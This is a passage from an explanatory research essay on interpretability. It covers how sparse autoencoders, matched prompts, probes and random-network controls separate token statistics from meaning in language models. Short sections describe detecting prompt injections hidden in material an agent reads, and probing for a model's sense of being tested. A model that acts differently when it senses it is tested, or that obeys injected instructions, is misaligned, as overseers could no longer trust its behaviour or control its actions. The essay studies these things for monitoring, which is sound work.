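h<sub>j</sub>(t) = λ<sub>j</sub> h<sub>j</sub>(t − 1) + (1 − λ<sub>j</sub>) a<sub>j</sub>(t)

Here a<sub>j</sub>(t) is the feature's activation at the current token. If a feature has an activation of 10 at one token and 0 afterwards, a memory of 0.1 gives states of 9, 0.9 and 0.09, while a memory of 0.9 gives 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The decoder reconstructs the language model's activation from these states, so a feature keeps a long memory after training only if it helps the reconstruction.

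Before building this, Luo and colleagues checked that ordinary SAE features persist. After a feature had been active, later activations still pointed partly in its direction. This persistence faded more slowly in real documents than in sequences of sentences taken from different documents, so it depended on the wider document as well as the current sentence.

Most features in the new SAEs had short memories. The slowest 1%, with the longest memories, tracked the subject of exam questions. Features chosen by memory alone predicted the subject nearly as well as features chosen using the subject labels. The slow features were harder to describe from the text that activated them. They activated more often at punctuation and conjunctions than the fast features, which tended to activate at nouns. Discarding every feature that activates at commas might therefore remove some that track the topic.

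Luo and colleagues also used the features to detect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. Fast features detected an injection best at the end of the passage that contained it, but slow features still carried a signal up to 350 tokens later. Part of that persistence comes from the SAE rather than the language model, because with λ at its maximum, a state keeps 70% of its value after 350 tokens even if the feature is never active again. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that both the carried-over state and renewed activation contribute. They also showed that pushing the model's activation along the slow features' directions changed its answer about whether an injection had occurred, but this doesn't show that the model had stored the signal for 350 tokens.

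### Is the lasting part the meaning?

How long a pattern lasts in a text is only a rough guide to whether it carries meaning. The word "not" can reverse a sentence in a single token, and capital letters or web-page code can continue for a thousand tokens without affecting what the text is about. A method that assigns lasting patterns to meaning would classify the formatting as meaning and the negation as syntax. The exam-question tests cannot rule this out, because a feature could identify a question by any pattern that continues through it, including its layout.

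Concepts also don't always vary smoothly across a text. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) notes that conceptual features often activate at scattered places. Its SAEs therefore train on the average activation across a whole span, so they can represent a concept even if it isn't active at neighbouring tokens.

Attempts to repeat the Temporal SAE results have had mixed outcomes. Bhalla and colleagues measured how abruptly features changed between tokens, with lower scores meaning smoother features. Luo and colleagues trained their own versions on the same two models:

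| Model | Features | Original score | Repeat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 160M | High-level | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Pythia 160M | Low-level | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 2B | High-level | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Low-level | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The Gemma result replicated exactly, but on Pythia the features meant to be smooth were the more abrupt group. Luo and colleagues also found no clear difference between the two groups in how long their signals lasted in the model's activations.

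The largest replication is by Wang and colleagues, who trained a Temporal SAE on Qwen3.5-9B-Base. One test was to match two passages from the same document that shared few words. The Temporal SAE put the right passage in its top five 64.1% of the time, the best result for any SAE that encodes one token at a time. Cross-Chunk, an SAE that learns to predict the average activation of a neighbouring passage, reached 77.0%. The Temporal SAE was also one of the two token-level SAEs that mostly missed backtracking when the usual verbal cues were absent. Encouraging features to persist evidently helped with topics, but the features still depended on particular words.

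Even this model is small by current standards. The largest model Dooms and Wilhelm used had 1.4 billion parameters, and Luo and colleagues ran their main tests on the same two small models as Bhalla and colleagues. Nobody appears to have repeated any of these separations on a model close to the current frontier.

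## Can formatting and common word statistics be cancelled before a circuit is read?

Token tables and temporal SAEs need training, but sometimes subtraction is enough. When two measurements share the nuisance signal but differ in the signal of interest, subtracting one from the other cancels the nuisance signal. McAnany and colleagues also subtracted the measurement at one end of a DNA fragment from the measurement at the other, although this cancelled the biology, which the two ends shared.

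Suppose a language model has to choose between two names, Anna and Ben, as the next word. Without any helpful context, its logits for them are 2.0 and 2.5, perhaps because Ben is more common in the training text. The context then adds 3 to Anna in prompt A and 3 to Ben in prompt B:

| | Anna | Ben | Anna − Ben |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt A | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Prompt B | 2.0 | 5.5 | −3.5 |

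Estimated from prompt A alone, the effect of the context would be 2.5, and from prompt B alone it would be 3.5. Both estimates also include the baseline gap between the names. With both prompts, half the difference between the signed values, 2.5 and −3.5, gives the context effect, (2.5 + 3.5)/2 = 3.0, and their mean gives the baseline gap, (2.5 − 3.5)/2 = −0.5.

Subtracting one name's logit from the other's removes anything that raises both equally, such as a sentence format that calls for a name. Comparing the two prompts then removes the baseline gap between the names. But this assumes that the context helps both names equally. If it added 4 to Ben's logit in prompt B, the same arithmetic would give a context effect of 3.5 and a baseline gap of −1.0, which is twice the true gap. A reader could not detect the mistake from the two numbers.

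### Matched prompts in circuit studies

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once. They measured the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one, which averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, or odds of about 35 to 1. They chose the names at random, so each name was right about as often as it was wrong, and differences in the names' baseline logits should average out.

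To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers paired each sentence with a copy containing three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated and there was no right answer. They then ran the model on the original sentence, replacing one head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution from the copy. If a head responds only to the sentence format, this swap changes almost nothing. For three heads in the later layers, it sharply reduced the logit difference. These heads copy whichever name they attend to.

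Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads and tested it by switching off the other heads. Setting those heads' outputs to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on their usual output, so the team replaced each output with its average over sentences of the same format. Suppose a head's output is 7, of which 5 is the same in every sentence with that format and 2 depends on the names. Setting the output to zero removes all 7, while replacing it with the average removes only the 2.

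Each token position in each sentence template had its own average, because the tenth token might be a verb in one template and a name in another. The averages came from the three-name sentences because every original sentence repeats a name. Averages over the originals would have kept the information that a name was repeated, so the circuit would have seemed to work without the heads that detect repetition.

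This method deliberately leaves a lot out of the explanation. The 26 heads do the task only while the switched-off heads keep supplying their average output. Wang and colleagues also left the model's other main components, the MLP layers, running. When they removed every MLP layer after the first, the model failed at the task. So the circuit explains how the model chooses between two names, but explains much less about how it comes to expect a name.

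Current studies use the same ingredients on larger models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, paired prompts such as "The parents" and "The parent" and measured the logit of "are" minus that of "is" in Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each neuron roughly as follows:

score = (activation on "The parents" − activation on "The parent") × effect on the logit difference

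A neuron that responds equally to both prompts scores zero, however active it is. About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly complete circuit. Replacing all the other neurons with their averages preserved almost the whole logit difference, and replacing only these 200 removed almost all of it.

Arora and colleagues also scored neurons without the partner prompt, using the full activation instead of the difference between the two prompts, and still found small circuits. But they kept "are" minus "is" as the measure, so anything that raised both verbs' scores equally still cancelled out.

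### What a logit difference can hide

In another experiment, Arora and colleagues asked a version of the same model questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and this time traced the sum of the five highest logits. One neuron they found promotes state capitals in general, and adjusting its strength made the model name the state instead of its capital in most examples. If they had measured "Austin" minus "Sacramento", the effect of a neuron that raises both equally would have cancelled out, and they would have missed a real step in the computation.

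When a logit difference grows, it also can't show whether the right answer gained or the wrong one lost, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns. The choice of measure can change where a fact seems to be stored. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) swapped in activations from another prompt to trace how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. The ratio it used to compare token positions was 4.33 for the subject's last token when measured with probability, but only 1.22 with the logit difference.

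Still, an unmatched comparison can be much worse. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran GPT-2 small on 300 sentences of the Mary and John kind and compared SAE features between the 61 failures and the 239 successes. The feature that differed most was labelled "cryptographic keys". It was active almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of those 45 sentences, compared with 19 of the other 255. Deleting the feature did not help, as accuracy on the "keys" sentences went from 6.7% to 4.4%. In five runs with newly generated sentences, the model always had trouble with "the keys", but this feature differed most in only one run.

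Two matched comparisons would have separated these questions. Changing only "the keys" to "the ball" in each sentence would show how that change affects the model's internal activity. Comparing failures with successes among sentences with the same object would show what else causes failure.

The failures may also involve words other than the two names, which a logit difference ignores. Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted an answer as correct only if the first word the model produced was the right name. A model that continued "gave the keys to" with "the" would fail their test even if it gave Mary a higher logit than John. That may partly explain why they measured 79.7% accuracy, while Wang and colleagues found that the same model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

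### Subtracting "yes" and "no"

Subtracting an average can also remove the effect of prompt format. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to tell from a model's activations whether an answer is true, without using labels. They gave the model each question twice, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two activations differ because the prompts end in different words and because one answer is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, they subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No".

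If "Yes" adds 4 to an activation, truth adds 1 and falsehood subtracts 1, then "Yes" prompts have an activation of 5 when true and 3 when false. When half of them are true, their average is 4, and subtracting it leaves +1 for true prompts and −1 for false ones. When all of them are true, their average is 5, so subtracting it removes the truth signal along with the effect of "Yes".

Burns and colleagues computed these averages separately for each of about nine prompt wordings per dataset, which also removes any constant effect of the wording. They then trained a probe to give each pair two probabilities of being true that add up to 1, with one of them close to 0:

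loss = [p(yes) + p(no) − 1]<sup>2</sup> + min(p(yes), p(no))<sup>2</sup>

Across five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration. Its accuracy also varied about half as much between wordings.

But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions, not just truth, can satisfy this loss perfectly. They then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about the sentiment of film reviews. Many of the probes learned to tell Banana from Shed, and their accuracy on sentiment fell to chance. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted Alice's opinion.

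This is puzzling at first, because both prompts in a pair end with the same word, so its effect should cancel. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain that the word can also change how the model represents "positive" and "negative". Suppose the gap between the two activations in a pair averages 5 with Banana and 1 with Shed, and the right answer shifts it up or down by 1:

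| Ending and right answer | Gap | Minus overall average (3) | Minus that word's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banana, positive | 6 | +3 | +1 |
| Banana, negative | 4 | +1 | −1 |
| Shed, positive | 2 | −1 | +1 |
| Shed, negative | 0 | −3 | −1 |

Subtracting a separate average for each word, instead of the overall average, makes the sign of the gap depend on the right answer rather than on the word.

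A researcher who doesn't know about Banana and Shed can't compute those separate averages directly, so Laurito and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to find the groups. They clustered the midpoints of the pairs, where the difference between the true and false versions should cancel, and then normalised each cluster separately. On Mistral 7B, this raised the probe's accuracy with random words from 53% to 77%. With Alice's opinion in the prompt, accuracy rose from 56% to 77%, but a simpler probe based on the direction of greatest variation rose only from 68% to 69%. Asking for a careful professor's answers also changed the probes' accuracy, and clustering did nothing to prevent this.

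The method assumes that the midpoint contains no information about the right answer. That is questionable for film reviews, because both prompts contain the review. If the algorithm grouped the glowing reviews together, "positive" would be right for every pair in that cluster, and subtracting the cluster's average would remove the signal the probe needs.

Researchers who know the nuisance in advance can balance the examples instead of clustering them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a 2024 finding that a truth direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes truth with whether the statement is affirmative or negated. Adding negated statements separates the two, much as prompt B separates the context effect from the names' baseline gap.

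Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested probes of this kind and several prompting methods on Llama 3.1 8B. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each mathematics problem and altered one of the two, chosen at random. Extra punctuation changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 percentage points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Saying that a character agreed with the solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. The small effect of punctuation doesn't prove that the subtraction removed the punctuation signal, since methods without any subtraction were also little affected. The model may represent punctuation less strongly than agreement.

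They also varied the share of correct solutions in the training data. In theory, the subtraction should remove truth when the solutions are all correct or all incorrect. The probes did much worse when all the solutions were correct, but they did as well as usual, or better, when all were incorrect. Canavan and colleagues tried Laurito and colleagues' clustering on only some of their tests and concluded that it did not change the overall findings.

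### When the wording is the contrast

Matching two prompts cancels only what they share. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied a common method of finding a direction for "this is a test", which takes the average activations on prompts that announce a test and subtracts the average on prompts that suggest ordinary use. He wrote six framings of each kind and used the same tasks in all 36 pairings.

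The subtraction cancelled the tasks almost perfectly. Directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical, compared with only 0.37 for directions from different pairs of framings. The particular way a test is announced appears on only one side of the subtraction, so it stays in the result along with whatever the model represents about being tested. The direction therefore partly tracks the form of the prompt, as Devbunova's standard probe does.

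When Noël changed only the framing for ordinary use on four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between model size and the strength of the supposed test awareness reversed from +0.94 to −0.82. Averaging over many framings would help, but adding more tasks would not. About 27% of the variance in the directions was still common to all 36 combinations.

### Subtracting the base model

Instead of comparing two prompts on one model, researchers can compare two models on one prompt. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied models fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 passages of unrelated text, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

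δ<sub>j</sub> = average of (fine-tuned activation at j − original activation at j)

Activations this early in a text depend heavily on the current token and its position. Both models receive the same tokens in the same positions, so most of this dependence should cancel. The original model serves as the background, much as ChromBPNet's frozen bias model does.

The remainder was easy to read. One version of Qwen 2.5 7B had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. When Minder and colleagues inserted its difference vector into a prompt designed to turn vectors into words, the results included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". They also gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned for. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the general purpose in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that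 had 50 questions but no activation differences.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the easily readable signal in the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations was mostly overfitting. When every fine-tuning example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, they changed the fine-tuned model's activations only along the difference vector, restoring the original model's value there. Predictions on the fine-tuning text got worse, while predictions on ordinary text improved in two of three models. In the third, a Gemma model, the activations had changed so much that restoring the original value along almost any direction did some damage. Subtracting activations works best when the two models still represent things in the same way.

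Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data greatly reduced the trace, even when there was only a tenth as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data. With equal amounts of each, the agents generally could no longer identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. In one Llama model, the mixing also weakened the false beliefs, which may account for some of the reduction in the trace. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace.

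An average over unrelated text will also miss rare behaviour. If fine-tuning shifts an activation by 10 in only one passage out of a thousand, the average difference is 0.01. The method finds what fine-tuning changed across all text, which may be the least interesting part of what the model learned.

### Removing the word-pair network

Word statistics could be handled the same way if a distinct part of the model computed them. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched for the part of a trained model that predicts the next token from the current one alone. They froze the weights and learned which to keep and which to set to zero, so that the remaining network would match the frequencies of word pairs with as few weights as possible.

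About 10 million weights were enough to closely match the word-pair predictions, whatever the model's size. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the weights, not counting the token vectors, had a correlation of 0.96 with those predictions, compared with 0.63 for the full model. Most of the subnetwork's weights were in MLP layers, with the largest share in the first MLP layer.

Removing the subnetwork made the model write incoherent text that repeated a single common token. Removing an equally large random set of weights, spread over the layers in the same way, had almost no effect, so the number of weights removed does not alone explain the damage.

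The position of these weights probably explains the failure. ChromBPNet adds its bias model's logits at the end, so nothing else in the network depends on them. In a language model, every later layer depends on the first layer's output. Chang and Bergen found that the first layer rotates activations sharply away from the current token and towards a prediction of the next. The later layers have learned to work with the result. Some of the weights may also do more than make word-pair predictions. As training went on, the subnetwork needed more weights to match those predictions equally well, perhaps because the model had begun to reuse the original weights for subtler ones.

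The search may also find subnetworks that the model did not learn. Chang and Bergen found word-pair subnetworks even in models with random weights, especially after giving those models trained token vectors. A search over millions of weights can evidently assemble a simple predictor from parts that did not already serve that function. The damage from removing a subnetwork is therefore better evidence of its importance than its accuracy is.

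Chang and Bergen propose working in the opposite direction, by starting with the word-pair subnetwork alone, adding a suspected circuit, and seeing how the predictions change. This would be another matched comparison, since the two networks would share the word statistics and differ only in the circuit. They have not yet tried it. A circuit that depends on other parts of the model would appear to do nothing in this test, even if it matters in the full model.

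## How can a separation in a language model be checked?

Subtracting token identity or position from a language model's activations always leaves a remainder, which can look meaningful even if the subtraction went wrong. The work on ChromBPNet suggests five checks, and the table pairs each with a counterpart for language models. The last column records whether anyone appears to have tried that counterpart on the token table that Dooms and Wilhelm added to an SAE. Their token table is the clearest example so far of a nuisance model for activations.

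| Chromatin | Language model | Tried on the token table? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search the bias model for transcription factor motifs | Search the nuisance model for meaning | No |
| Insert Tn5's preferred sequences into neutral DNA | Insert tokens into unrelated text | Partly: single tokens, without any text |
| Insert a GATA1 motif in cells that lack GATA factors | Use a word where its suspected meaning is absent | No |
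| Measure the enzyme's cuts in naked DNA | Repeat the analysis on a network with random weights | No |
| Compare Tn5 with DNase-I | Compare two dictionaries with different nuisance signals | No |

### Looking for meaning in the nuisance model

Pampari and colleagues can search a bias model for misplaced biology because catalogues list the motifs of known transcription factors. No such catalogue exists for meanings, but researchers can check whether particular kinds of meaning have been lost. To check whether the table has absorbed the usual meanings of words, they could take words with a common and a rare sense, such as "bank", and count how often a dictionary feature marks each sense. If features mark the rare sense much more reliably than features in an ordinary SAE do, the table has probably absorbed the common one.

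For probes, researchers can build the nuisance model as a separate classifier. *Excess Separability*, a 2026 paper on nuisance-controlled probing, tests whether a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data by probing for a difference between two sets of questions. The sets may also differ in wording, so the method requires two controls. The first is a task with random labels, which measures how much the probe can learn regardless of what the labels mean. The second is the strongest classifier that can be built from the surface differences alone. If the probe is right 90% of the time and the surface classifier 85%, surface differences could explain most of the probe's accuracy. The surface classifier is not given the model's activations, so it cannot learn anything that only the activations contain.

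### Changing only the nuisance signal

Dooms and Wilhelm tested single tokens, which activated fewer than 5% of the features in their SAEs with a table. This resembles inserting a Tn5 motif, but it is an easier test because the tokens had no surrounding text. The table vectors were also initialized as scaled copies of the activations for these isolated tokens, so the test used the inputs on which the table was most likely to do well. A word in mid-sentence might still activate features that it does not activate alone.

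Ma and colleagues' method of inserting tokens into unrelated passages would be a fairer test, but they used it on SAEs without a table. One could run it on two SAEs that differ only in whether they have a table. If the table works, it should reduce the share of features that respond to inserted words without reducing the response to paraphrases that keep the meaning but change the words.

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) applies the same logic to probes. Suppose a probe is meant to score a reviewer's opinion of a restaurant's service. Reviewers who like the food often like the service too, so a probe that partly measures opinions of the food can still predict the labels well. One can check for this by changing what the review says about the food, keeping what it says about the service the same, and seeing whether the score changes.

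A negative control keeps the nuisance but lacks the signal. The GATA1 control worked because biologists knew from separate measurements that GM12878 cells do not express GATA factors. In text, the control for a feature that supposedly detects backtracking could be "Please wait by the entrance", which contains "wait" but no backtracking. Somebody has to judge that the meaning is absent, though, which is easier for backtracking than for something like sarcasm.

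Passing a test that rejects negative controls does not prove that a label is right. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested SAE features from two small Pythia models, labelling each with the next token that was most over-represented when the feature was active. A feature passed if that token came next more than four times as often when the feature was active as in the text overall. All 16 sham features failed, including random directions and scrambled copies of real features. If a label is right, deleting the feature should damage predictions of the labelled token more than other predictions. When strongly enriched features were deleted one at a time, this happened for only 45% of those that could be evaluated, compared with 0.5% of control features matched for activity.

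The enrichment was therefore informative but often misleading. Some of the remaining 55% may still have correct labels, since other features can compensate for a deleted one. Every label in this experiment was a token, so a feature could pass both tests and still represent only token statistics.

### Networks with random weights

Naked DNA keeps the sequences an enzyme responds to but lacks the proteins. A language model with random weights is a similar control. Each token still enters the network as its own vector, but the network has learned nothing about what tokens mean or which ones tend to follow each other. If an SAE finds features there that are as convincing as those it finds in a trained model, such features are poor evidence of learned computation.

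Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of the models:

| Version | Vectors for the tokens | Other weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Randomised except token vectors | Trained | Random |
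| Fully randomised | Random | Random |
| Step 0 | As before training | As before training |
| Control | New random vector at each occurrence | Trained |

In the randomised versions, each matrix had new weights drawn with the same mean and variance as its trained weights. The main SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens of web text and kept 32 features active per token.

They then sampled 100 features from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation of each from the text that activated it. To score an explanation, they showed the same model passages with some tokens marked and asked whether the marks fitted the feature. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The random versions scored relatively badly at the smallest model sizes, but the gap narrowed as size increased. Reconstruction measures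 were also broadly similar for trained and random versions.

The features themselves were different. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over tokens. If π<sub>v</sub> is the share of the activation that falls on token v, the token entropy is

H = −Σ π<sub>v</sub> log π<sub>v</sub>

A feature that responds only to the token "told" has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of log 8, or 2.08. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models. In the random models it tended to be lower, and the features did not become more complex in later layers.

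Explanation scores measure how easy a feature is to describe, and single words are among the easiest things to describe. Removing token identity could therefore lower a dictionary's scores while making the dictionary more useful. High entropy does not prove that a feature captures meaning either. The control had high entropy in every layer, because a token whose vector keeps changing cannot activate the same feature consistently. Eight unrelated words also give the same entropy as eight words for one idea.

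Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks yield tidy features because language is already made of many elements of which only a few are present at once. Suppose an input is x = Dz, where z is a list of such elements and D holds their directions. A layer with random weights W turns it into

Wx = (WD)z

Only the directions of the elements have changed, so an SAE can still find them. In toy experiments, random networks sometimes seemed to make this structure more pronounced, and Heap and colleagues leave open whether this matters more than preserving it. They conclude only that these scores do not show that SAEs find anything extra in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing extra.

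### Why a random network is a poor source of bias

A random network lacks the nuisance signals that a language model acquires in training, such as how common a word is or what usually precedes it. Subtracting a nuisance model built from the random network would therefore leave those signals in the trained one. Similarly, correcting chromatin data with the naked-DNA bias model left G and C patterns behind.

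Suppose a trained model's activation at "Francisco" along some direction is 9, with 6 coming from the token, 2 from the familiar pair "San Francisco" and 1 from something about the city. At best, subtracting the random network's activation would remove the 6 and leave 3, 2 of which is still nuisance. In practice even the 6 would not cancel, because random weights represent the token in a different direction.

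Other null models are closer to the working model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning experiment in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. It recommends testing findings against several altered networks, including ones with a single block re-randomised and ones from partway through training. The partly trained network seems the best counterpart to closed chromatin. Language models learn word frequencies first, then pairs and longer sequences, so an early checkpoint should contain many token statistics and little else. But models don't switch from learning statistics to learning meaning at a clear point, and directions can shift as training continues, so an early checkpoint would be safer as a comparison than as something to subtract.

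Chang and Bergen used random networks to check their word-pair subnetworks, but nobody appears to have trained an SAE with a token table on a random network. If the table works, the random network should have few explainable features left, while the trained one keeps many. If the random network's features score as well as they did without the table, the table has missed something, perhaps mixtures of neighbouring tokens.

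### Dictionaries with random parts

Random weights test what the language model contributes. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested what the SAE's own training contributes, by leaving the language model alone and randomising part of the SAE. They built three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change.
- **Frozen encoder:** random weights fix what each feature responds to, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
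- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. Besides reconstruction and automatic explanations, one task was to predict a concept, such as a text's sentiment or a person's profession, from the one or five most relevant features. In another, they edited features to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. These are the results for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma:

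| Task | Trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Concept from five features | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing one fact | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Explanations scored 0.88 for the soft-frozen version and 0.90 for the trained SAE. No single baseline comes close to trained SAEs on every task, so Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say that the baselines match them. Across models and layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on single-feature prediction and 20 of 30 on editing. Some of the ties are weak evidence of equal performance. At layer 19 of Gemma, every SAE scored about 0.5 on editing, but an edit that did nothing would score about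 the same, because the score averages success at changing the chosen fact with success at preserving the others.

The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. If u is a random starting direction and f is a real feature at right angles to it, the decoder may learn

w = 0.8u + 0.6f

This direction satisfies the constraint and still has a similarity of 0.6 with the real feature. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the possible similarity to about 0.31. At that limit, prediction from one feature scored 0.64 and editing scored 0.68, so partly learned directions don't explain most of the baseline's success. However, the encoder could still learn, and the activations in all three baselines came from a trained model, so even a random direction through them can respond to something meaningful.

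Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They mixed 3,200 features, some far more common than others, into activations with 100 dimensions. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all among the most common. The fourth recovered 43%. Common tokens similarly dominate ordinary SAEs, so a dictionary trained after token identity is removed might just learn the next most common patterns.

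Learned features sometimes clearly outperform random ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compared an SAE with a random dictionary of the same width and nearly the same average number of active features, giving rare features more weight in both. On biomedical matching tasks, the SAE led by 0.10 to 0.13 in mean reciprocal rank, the average of a score that is 1 when the right match comes first, ½ when it comes second, and so on. A test on which random dictionaries do worse is better suited to detecting the benefit of a token table. Researchers could also keep the table and freeze the dictionary at random values. If the scores hardly fell, the learned dictionary would have contributed little to them.

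### Agreement between training runs

In chromatin, the most convincing check was that models of Tn5 and DNase-I data agreed better after correction. The usual test of agreement between SAEs is to retrain them from different random starting weights. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) did this 96 times for one layer of GPT-2, with the same text in the same order. They counted a feature as reappearing if another run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs) and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%).

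Unstable features tended to be about spelling. Among features with reasonably accurate explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of explanations for unstable features and 11.3% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. Deleting unstable features also damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than deleting stable ones, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable features because they were active less often.

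Together, however, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. The individual directions within that region changed. This can happen when several features lie in one plane. Many sets of directions can describe the plane about equally well, and the starting weights determine which set an SAE learns. In an artificial example with 20 features in a plane, a learned feature from that group reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This is an identification problem like the one between openness and enzyme preference. A feature may therefore fail to reappear because the SAE divided up a real pattern differently.

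Gerasimov and colleagues then repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply and most features became unstable, although automatic explanations could still score highly. Stability therefore detected a difference that explanation scores can miss, but it may not be a difference in meaning. Random initialisation also scrambles the token vectors, so related words no longer have similar vectors. With about 50,000 tokens and 16,384 features, an SAE would have to group unrelated tokens, and different runs might group them differently. Repeating the test with trained token vectors and random weights elsewhere, as in one of Heap and colleagues' versions, would show how much of the stability comes from the token vectors alone.

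The larger weakness is that every run used the same text. The two kinds of comparison look roughly like this:

| Measurement | Shared | Different |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tn5 and DNase-I | Openness | Enzyme preferences |
| Two SAE training runs | Meaning and token statistics | Starting weights |

Agreement between the enzymes is evidence for openness because their preferences differ. When SAEs agree, that rules out accidents of the starting weights, but if "told" is common in the training text, training favors a feature for it in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues' stable features did include some for single words. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a stricter matching rule, which requires both a feature's encoder and decoder weights to match, but that would not solve this problem.

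It would still be worth training a token table repeatedly from different starting points, because the starting point affects how the table and dictionary divide the signal. If the features left in the dictionary also changed, that would show the division was partly arbitrary. But even if they stayed the same, the table could have absorbed the usual meaning of "bank" every time.

A better counterpart to the second enzyme would be translation, which changes the tokens but keeps the meaning. Researchers could train separate SAEs, each with its own token table, on English text and its French translation, then check whether features from the two activate on corresponding passages. The features should agree more once the tables account for token identity. Features for names, numbers and layout would also agree, since those survive translation. Each table might also absorb the usual meanings of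 words in its language, and this comparison would miss that shared error.
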